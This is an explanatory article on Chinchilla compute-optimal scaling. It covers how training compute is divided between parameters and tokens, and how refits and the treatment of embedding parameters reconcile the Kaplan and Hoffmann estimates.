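# Chinchilla compute-optimal scaling and the comparison of models trained at different compute budgets

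## Why models of different size and budget are hard to compare

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, developers feed text through it, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) largely determine how much arithmetic a training run takes. Researchers call this amount the training compute (C) and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

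Compute is expensive, so it matters how a developer divides it between a bigger model and more text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, and that the large models of the day had too many parameters for the text they trained on. The result is known as Chinchilla, after the model the team built to test it. Analysts have since used it to measure how much less compute a given level of ability needs each year. Two invented models, scored by their share of correct answers on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), show why such a measure is needed.

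| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Release year | 2021 | 2023 |
| Parameters | 200 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 6 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.5 | 120 |
| Benchmark score | 45% | 70% |

B is a quarter of A's size, trained on twenty times as much text, and scores 25 points higher. Part of that gap may come from a larger compute budget, and part from a better division of the budget between size and text. B's developer also had two more years of research to draw on, with better network designs and training procedures and cleaner data. The scores alone are not enough to separate these causes, because the scores are in percentage points and the causes are not. Analysts therefore express all of these causes in compute.

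### Compute, loss and power laws

The usual estimate of training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In a transformer, the network design behind most large language models, nearly all the work consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the products. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, since it needs one round of multiplications to carry the error back through the network and another to compute the corrections. That adds 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and over the whole run

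C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For model A this gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The same calculation for B gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much, although B is the smaller model.

The rule assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. It also omits some computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, though this is small when the network is wide. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate. For Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while the team's own figure is a quarter higher, at 6.3 × 10²³. An error of that size hardly matters when two budgets differ fivefold, but it matters a good deal when testing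 whether a new method reduces compute by 20 per cent.

Training aims to lower the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Even an ideal predictor would have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this minimum at 1.69 for their mixture of text, which corresponds to a probability of about 18 per cent on the right token. The part of the loss above the minimum is called the reducible loss, and a small difference in total loss is a larger percentage of it. If one model has a loss of 2.00 and another has 1.95, the second model's total loss is only 2.5 per cent lower, but its reducible loss is 16 per cent lower (0.26 rather than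 0.31).

Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows power laws, meaning that every doubling of an input shrinks the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters, with ample data, multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute, spent as well as possible, their exponent is about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent. (Their equations have no floor, though they remark that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor in, so that their power laws describe the reducible part.)

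Such a law can also be used to estimate compute from loss, but small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a 5 per cent lower loss corresponds to 2.8 times the compute, and a 1 per cent error in measuring the loss becomes a 22 per cent error in the compute. More fundamentally, loss depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so losses that two developers publish for their own data are usually not comparable. For models like A and B, benchmark scores are almost the only evidence an analyst has.

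### Turning a score gap into compute

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains in accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89 to 94. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors by a factor of about 500, while the second cuts them by less than half.

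Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency, the compute-equivalent gain. They devised it for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, but it works for any change of method:

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method, dividing the compute optimally, and record its score.
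2. Spend the same C with the new method and record the higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher score, again with an optimal division.
4. The gain is C′/C.

Suppose the old method scores 50 per cent with 10²² FLOP and the new one scores 60 per cent with the same compute. If the old method would need 5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 60 per cent, the gain is a factor of 5. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain, so the new run's effective compute is 5 × 10²² FLOP relative to the old method.

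A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean the method is as useful overall as five times the compute. Teaching a model to use a calculator greatly improves its arithmetic but not its knowledge of history. The most extreme case in Davidson and colleagues' survey is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences. It showed a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests.

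Steps 1 and 3 assume an optimal split so that the effects of budget, split and method can be separated. Suppose that, with a better split, A's developer could have reached the same 45 per cent on half the compute, 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and B's developer could have reached 70 per cent on 1.2 × 10²⁴. (B has far more text per parameter than the optimum, which developers often accept because a small model is cheaper to run.) Suppose also that the methods of 2021, with an optimal split, would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 70 per cent. Measured by the compute those methods would need with an optimal split, B is then 20 times above A. The larger budget accounts for a factor of 5. The better split accounts for a factor of 1.33, because A used 2 times the compute it needed and B used 1.5 times. Better algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of 3.

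An analyst who ignores the split will attribute a factor of 4 to the methods instead of 3. Over two years, that works out to a factor of 2 per year instead of the correct 1.7.

The 1.33 could instead be counted as algorithmic progress, since finding the right split was itself a piece of research. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) treat the Chinchilla split as an algorithmic innovation and calculate that it cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time. Either convention works as long as the factor is counted only once. The label "algorithmic progress" also needs some care, because some of what it covers may not be algorithmic. In the February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues that much of the measured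 gain may come from better data.

The numbers in the example are stipulated, but in practice analysts have to estimate them. They convert a model's size and data to its loss, the loss to a benchmark score, and the score to the compute a reference method would have needed to reach it. They then use a series of these compute figures and the models' release dates to estimate a yearly rate. Some studies skip a step, for instance by holding a score fixed and not using the loss, but in every study an error at one step carries into all the later ones. The result can also depend heavily on what the analyst holds fixed. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) cites work on image classifiers in which the time for the required compute to halve differs by a factor of ten depending on the level of performance chosen.

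### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The speed of progress in methods can mean two things. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of ability falls. Frontier progress is how much improved methods raise the highest level of ability attainable with a given amount of compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure because both models being compared exist. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs only until they matched the 79.1 per cent accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. By 2019 the best of these designs needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months.

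The same authors defined effective compute at the frontier by asking what it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they reached current abilities, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the idea because nobody can observe it. They noted that clever physicists and mathematicians who knew no modern machine learning could work on the problems without access to modern results as a substitute, but this would be very expensive. They instead estimated growth in effective compute by multiplying two figures. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency at AlexNet's level improved 25-fold, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase.

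That product uses a catch-up figure, the 25, to make a claim about the frontier. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their work more speculative and thought the estimate was more likely to be too low than too high. When an ability first appears, the methods behind it may already have saved an enormous amount of compute that later comparisons don't capture. In their example, scaling up a 2013 Go system to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, could easily have taken at least 1,000 times more compute.

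Catch-up and frontier figures would agree if a new method saved the same factor at every budget. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* asks how much more compute 2020 algorithms would need to match those of 2024, and how much less 2024 algorithms would need to match those of 2020. People often treat the two answers as one number, but they can differ when savings depend on the budget. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 3 at 10²² FLOP and a factor of 30 at 10²⁵. Someone measuring at the smaller budget would report a tenth of the gain that a frontier developer gets at the larger one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give evidence for such a pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small budgets, whereas an earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. This possibility leads Forethought's *Notes on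 Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* to ask whether past algorithmic progress would have looked slower without the build-out of data centres.

Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, and so reproduce an ability with a fraction of the original compute. Epoch AI notes that distillation helps developers catch up faster but does not raise the ability achievable at the largest budget.

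A training run that used old methods at today's budgets would settle the frontier question. Nobody appears to have done one, because it would cost as much as a leading model and produce a worse one. Records of existing models can't replace such a run because, as Epoch AI observes, they don't show how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Gundlach and colleagues ran the closest experiments that Epoch AI's essay describes. Those experiments used up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and their results were used to infer gains at 10²³ FLOP, which is 100,000 times as much compute. Figures for the frontier are therefore extrapolations, which assume that what held at small budgets also holds at large ones.

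### Who uses the yearly rate

Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only improvements to the main training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates catch-up algorithmic progress at 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, including later training stages.

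Forecasters need such a number to estimate how soon a given effective compute will be affordable. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates when transformative AI might arrive, uses a baseline of 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80 per cent interval from about 1.8 to 6 times. The baseline comes from image classifiers, and a separate multiplier adjusts it for the change of field.

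People who model what happens once AI systems do AI research also use it, since the automated researchers would be producing better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that physical compute grew roughly 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and adds a further factor of 80 for four years of algorithms improving threefold a year. If they had improved tenfold a year, that factor would have been 10,000, and better algorithms would have contributed as much as the growth in physical compute.

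The catch-up rate is the relevant one for anyone worried about how soon a dangerous ability can be reproduced with little compute. Suppose the first model with some ability took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer with a tenth of that budget can do so after about two years, or after about seven months if the factor is 60.

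## The Chinchilla result: how to divide compute between size and data

Once a developer has fixed the training compute C, they still have to choose how to divide it between model size and data. Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, doubling the number of parameters N means halving the number of training tokens D. The split with the lowest loss lies somewhere between a tiny model trained on a vast amount of text and a vast model trained on very little. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as compute grows, most of it should go into a bigger model, and this shaped the largest models of the next two years.

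They estimated that the optimal number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the optimal number of tokens as C^0.27. The exponents must add up to 1 because N × D is proportional to C. For ten times the compute, that means about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens.

The argument behind the rule was that large models learn more from each token, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". In their experiments, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, a bigger model reached any given loss after fewer tokens than a smaller one. The way to reach that loss with the least compute was therefore to train a big model and stop well before its loss levelled off. By their calculation, training should stop when the loss is still about 10 per cent above its eventual level. Compared with training a model to within 2 per cent of that level, this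 takes 2.7 times the parameters but 65 per cent less compute for the same loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest dense models that followed. The last column is simply the tokens divided by the parameters.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
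| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

The figure of 300 billion training tokens comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Later teams mostly kept it and enlarged the model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that all six Gopher models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, were trained on 300 billion tokens each. MT-NLG, described in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on a tenth fewer tokens.

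None of the five models was too big for its compute budget under Kaplan and colleagues' rule. At Gopher's compute, the rule gives about 485 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question with more than 400 training runs, on models with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Most of the models in their analysis had over 500 million parameters, while many of those Kaplan and colleagues used had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data.

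One method uses the whole course of each run. During training, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Large steps make quick progress early on, and small steps at the end let the model settle at a lower loss. A run that is halfway through its schedule therefore has a higher loss than a run of the same size whose schedule ends at that point. To allow for this, the team trained every model size four times with schedules of different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. In each run the learning rate fell tenfold along a cosine curve. The analysis then had three steps:

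1. Smooth each run's loss curve and interpolate between its points, which gives a loss for every amount of compute the run had used so far.
2. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, find the run with the lowest loss, and note its size and the number of tokens it had processed by then.
3. Fit one power law to the sizes and another to the token counts.

On a graph, the losses from step 2 form the lower edge, or envelope, of all the training curves. Both exponents were 0.50, so parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Every point on the envelope came from the last 15 per cent of its run, near the end of the schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run, which Hoffmann and colleagues give as one reason for the different result.

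The isoFLOP method compares only finished runs. The team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, gave each model as many tokens as the budget allowed, and plotted final loss against the number of parameters. With 10²¹ FLOP, for example, a 1-billion-parameter model gets about 167 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model gets about 17 billion. At each budget, loss first falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models can't make full use of their data and the largest have too little data to make use of their size.

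The team found the bottom of each valley by fitting a parabola to the curve, with size on a logarithmic scale. A power law through the nine minima gave an exponent of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. When they repeated the calculation on random subsets of the data, the parameter exponent mostly stayed between 0.46 and 0.53, well below 0.73. In smaller versions of the experiment on other data, the parameter exponent was 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on code from GitHub.

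This is probably now the most popular of the three methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used it. The paper also shows that the method has a small built-in error, because the valley is not exactly a parabola. If the models range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, the parabola's lowest point misses the true optimum by a few per cent, even on artificial data with no noise. In that idealised case the proportional error is the same at every budget, so it leaves the exponent unchanged.

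The remaining method fits a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, and it would remain however long the training went on. B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from stopping after D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values were

E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28.

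Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the size term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by about 18 per cent. Theory for much simpler cases suggests exponents of one half, which would mean cuts of 29 per cent. The team see raising the exponents as a goal for future architectures and training methods.

A few odd runs can distort all five coefficients at once, so Hoffmann and colleagues measured error with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. A numerical search for the best coefficients can also get stuck at a local optimum, so they started it from 4,500 different combinations and kept the best result. Researchers still use this procedure. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), for example, describes experiments with the same error measure and range of starting values.

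### Why equal exponents give a fixed ratio

With a formula for the loss, the best split becomes a short exercise in calculus. Because C = 6ND, a developer who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Putting that into the formula leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, and setting the derivative to zero gives

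αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The left side is proportional to the reduction in loss from 1 per cent more parameters, and the right side to the reduction from 1 per cent more tokens. The two sides are equal at the optimum, because otherwise the developer could lower the loss by moving compute between parameters and tokens.

Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β)

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, with b = α/(α + β)

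where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The exponent for parameters has β, from the data term, in its numerator, and the exponent for tokens has α. This is because the quantity whose term shrinks more slowly has to grow faster to compensate. In the fitted formula, α is slightly larger than β, so the data term shrinks more slowly and tokens should grow a little faster than parameters, with a = 0.46 and b = 0.54.

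Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the optimal number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt/N_opt = (1/G²) × (C/6)^(b − a)

If α and β are equal, then a and b are both 0.5, the power of C is zero, and the ratio is the same at every budget. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio rises by about 22 per cent with the fitted values and falls by almost two-thirds with Kaplan and colleagues' exponents.

Equal exponents make the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, but its value depends on G, and so on A and B. The well-known figure of 20 comes from the optimal sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues calculated from their training curves. These pair 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens, 10 billion with 205 billion, and 1 trillion with 21.2 trillion. The textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as D ≈ 20N and warns that it is optimal only for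 minimising training loss at a fixed training budget.

### The split at Gopher's budget

Hoffmann and colleagues then asked how they should have used the compute that went into Gopher. They took that compute to be 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure from the original Gopher work rather than their own slightly higher count.

For the loss formula, C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The exponents matter to more than two decimal places here, because the formula raises such a large number to the power a. With 0.34 and 0.28, the optimum comes out at about 32 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion. The difference is due to rounding. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the more precise values α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file. These give G = 1.30 and a = 0.4565, and so

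N_opt = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.4565 ≈ 40 billion parameters

D_opt = 9.6 × 10²² / (4.0 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 trillion tokens.

(*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gets round the same rounding problem with exponents of 0.336 and 0.283.)

The other two methods gave larger models. The exponents in the table below are the published ones. The remaining figures come from the published optima, except those for Kaplan and colleagues and the isoFLOP entry at Gopher's budget, which come from extending their power laws.

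| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size at Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters | Tokens per parameter at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 20 | 21 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | about 61 billion | 20 | 27 |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 27 | 94 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 485 billion | about 20 | about 0.3 |

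At 1 billion parameters, a size that both teams could train, all four rows are close together. Even Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives about 20 tokens per parameter there. The rows differ in how fast the data should grow with model size, so the gap becomes large only at much bigger sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues' own methods also diverge. At 1 trillion parameters, the loss formula gives more than four times as many tokens as the training curves do.

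Gopher's budget was nearly 200 times the largest isoFLOP budget. Extrapolating that far assumes that the optimal model size follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the team saw signs of a slight bend. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on the training-curve envelope, the slopes differed. The bend suggests that at high compute the best models may be even smaller than the power laws imply. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this explained why the loss formula gave a lower optimal size, since their fitting procedure put more weight on the larger runs. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the gap to a numerical search that had stopped too early, and their corrected coefficients bring the formula back to about 20 tokens per parameter.

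For a developer at Gopher's budget, the difference between 40 and 70 billion parameters matters less than it seems. The original formula, with the more precise exponents, gives these values for different ways of spending the same 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.165 | 0.082 | 0.247 |
| 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 0.225 |
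| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.143 | 0.228 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.053 | 0.212 | 0.266 |
| 1 trillion | 0.096 trillion | 0.035 | 0.305 | 0.340 |

The loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Going from 40 to 70 billion parameters raises the loss by only 0.003, which would be very hard to detect in a real comparison. Going from 70 to 280 billion raises it by another 0.037. At 280 billion, the data term is four times the size term, so more parameters can do little to lower the loss, while more text could still lower it a good deal.

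### Chinchilla against Gopher

All three methods implied that Gopher was at least four times too big. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They chose the top of their range of 40 to 70 billion parameters for data and computing efficiency. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, roughly the whole of MassiveText, the collection of web pages, books, news and code that DeepMind had used for Gopher.

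Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each is half as wide. The team treat the two models' training budgets as equal. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla's budget was 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth larger than Gopher's, but this difference is too small to explain much of what follows.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A group of experienced forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in early 2022.

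The gap was wider on BIG-bench, a varied collection of language and reasoning tasks. Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent over 62 tasks, against 54.4 per cent for Gopher, though it did worse than Gopher on four of them. It also scored higher on reading comprehension questions from high-school English exams (82.3 against 71.6 per cent). On some common-sense tests the two models differed little or not at all. Both scored 81.8 per cent on PIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday physical situations.

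Chinchilla also performed about as well as MT-NLG, which has over seven times as many parameters and took roughly one and a half times the compute to train. Chinchilla was more accurate at predicting the last word of a passage (77.4 against 76.6 per cent) and slightly less accurate on PIQA. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained MT-NLG with different data and methods, so this comparison is weaker evidence about how to divide compute between size and data than the one with Gopher.

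The most direct check on the loss formula is to compare how well the two models predict text. The team measured their loss on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, in bits per byte, which does not depend on how text is divided into tokens. Chinchilla had the lower loss on all 19 subsets. The improvement ranged from about 3 per cent on mathematics problems to 16 per cent on old books from Project Gutenberg.

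Given the two models' sizes and token counts, the formula predicts that Chinchilla's total loss on the team's own mixture of text will be only 2.4 per cent lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla's actual improvement was larger than this on every subset of the Pile. The Pile is different text, so the figures need not match, but there are also reasons to think that the split of compute between size and data was not the only cause of the improvement.

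One problem is test leakage. Chinchilla trained on more than four times as many tokens as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include passages that also appear in the tests. It is hard to tell how much of the gain on old books comes from better prediction and how much from training on the same books. Hoffmann and colleagues raise this problem and so put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering tests, where they consider leakage less of a concern.

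The training method had changed as well. DeepMind trained Gopher with Adam, a standard algorithm for updating the parameters, and Chinchilla with a variant called AdamW. For Chinchilla, the team also kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, altered the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and slightly changed the proportions of web pages and books. Some of these changes help regardless of how compute is split between size and data. When the team trained a 680-million-parameter model both ways, the Chinchilla set-up reached a clearly lower loss. They did not train a large model with Gopher's split and Chinchilla's set-up, so nobody knows how much of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU is due to the split.

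A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the split much better. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives an optimum of 4.68 billion parameters, while the training curves give 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model, which was trained on about 60 billion tokens compared with 35 billion for the larger one, finished with the lower loss. This is good evidence that Kaplan and colleagues' optimum was too large at that budget, but it cannot confirm that the trend continues up to Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger.

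Chinchilla and Gopher are the only two comparable runs at that scale. The team trained each of them only once and had no runs at intermediate budgets. The two runs make a strong case that Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, particularly since Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, but they are not enough to find the best size. A model with 40 or 100 billion parameters might have done as well as Chinchilla. The loss predicted by the formula changes little near its minimum, which suggests that the difference would have been small.

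Because Chinchilla is smaller, it also needs roughly a quarter of Gopher's compute to run and a quarter of the memory for its parameters. These savings would have made the new split attractive even if the two models had scored the same.

The new split requires far more text, and the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when text runs out. All the runs behind the three estimates used less than one full pass of the data, so nearly every token was new to the model. Chinchilla's own training repeated some data. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens included the web pages in MassiveText 1.24 times on average and Wikipedia 3.4 times. A compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, about nine times as many as MassiveText contains. A developer without that much text would have to repeat some of it, and the loss formula counts repeated tokens as if they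 were as useful as new ones.

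## How well the optimal ratio is known

At Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula gave a smaller optimal model than their other two methods did, and all three methods contradicted Kaplan and colleagues' rule. Later work has explained most of both disagreements, but it has also shown how much the estimated ratio depends on which training runs a team uses and how it fits them.

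### Refitting the loss formula

Besiroglu and colleagues first had to recover the data from a figure in which Hoffmann and colleagues had plotted their runs as dots. Each dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the loss. Besiroglu's team converted the figure to a format that stores each dot's coordinates and colour as numbers, then matched the colours to the scale beside the plot. The scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01.

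This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs. They left five out of the main fit because those models had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of other models with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and it is unclear why their losses were so high.

The team then fitted the same formula with the same error measure. The table below shows the unrounded original values, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows follow from the coefficients.

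| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Best size at Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 59 | 18 |

The corrected optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens is nearly the same as Chinchilla's actual size and token count, so the formula's result no longer conflicts with those of the other two methods.

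Hoffmann and colleagues' search for the best coefficients stopped too early. Such a search ends when another step would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. Their program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, so each improvement looked hundreds of times smaller than it was and fell below the threshold too soon. One of the paper's lead authors has confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula worse still, because it makes the data term about 13 per cent too high for a run of 100 billion tokens.

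The early stop also explains why the original paper's estimate of the parameter exponent looked so precise, with an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that interval by refitting the formula to many random resamples of their runs, but each search barely moved from its starting point, so the results were nearly the same. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that justifying an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80 per cent interval is roughly 50 times wider. At budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, it allows for 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

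The agreement between the corrected formula and the figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends partly on leaving out five runs that nobody has explained. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit with those runs included and report an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter, but the coefficients they print for that fit imply a parameter exponent of 0.57 and only about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget. Czech and colleagues refitted the 217 recovered runs below 10²¹ FLOP and also got an exponent of 0.57, with coefficients that again imply about 6 tokens per parameter. Such sensitivity is common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that choices in the training set-up and the curve fitting can change the results significantly, and that papers often leave out details a reader would need to repeat the fit.

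### Why Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50 and suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the difference. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

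A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of both the parameter count and the compute. In a large model this makes little difference. If n is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, the total for Hoffmann and colleagues' models is close to

n + 47,491 × n^(1/3).

Embeddings add less than 5 per cent to a model with 1 billion non-embedding parameters, but they make up half of a model with 10 million and more than four-fifths of one with 1 million. Kaplan and colleagues counted only non-embedding parameters, and their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion of them, so the count left out most of the parameters in many of the models.

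Counting only n makes the best model size seem to grow too fast. When n grows tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, the whole model grows only 3.5-fold, from about 5.7 million to 20 million parameters.

Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan and colleagues' study to measure this effect. They used the Chinchilla loss formula to generate training curves for 20 models in the study's size range, then excluded embedding parameters and fitted a power law to the best model size at each compute budget. The parameter exponent was 0.74 with the formula's original coefficients and 0.78 with the corrected ones. Counting all parameters gives 0.46 and 0.51 instead. The power law is only a local approximation, and the exponent approaches these lower values as models grow and embeddings become a negligible share of their parameters.

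The simulation assumes the Chinchilla formula is right, so it shows that the two results are compatible but does not independently support either. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five very small models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and changed one choice at a time. Their baseline, which counts all parameters and uses the best learning rate for each size, gives an exponent of 0.49.

| Change from the baseline | Parameter exponent | Shift |
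|---|---|---|
| Leave out the embeddings | 0.74 | +0.25 |
| Use one learning rate for every model size | 0.58 | +0.09 |
| Lower the learning rate along one schedule per size (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.46 | −0.03 |
| Use schedules of several lengths per size (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.00 |

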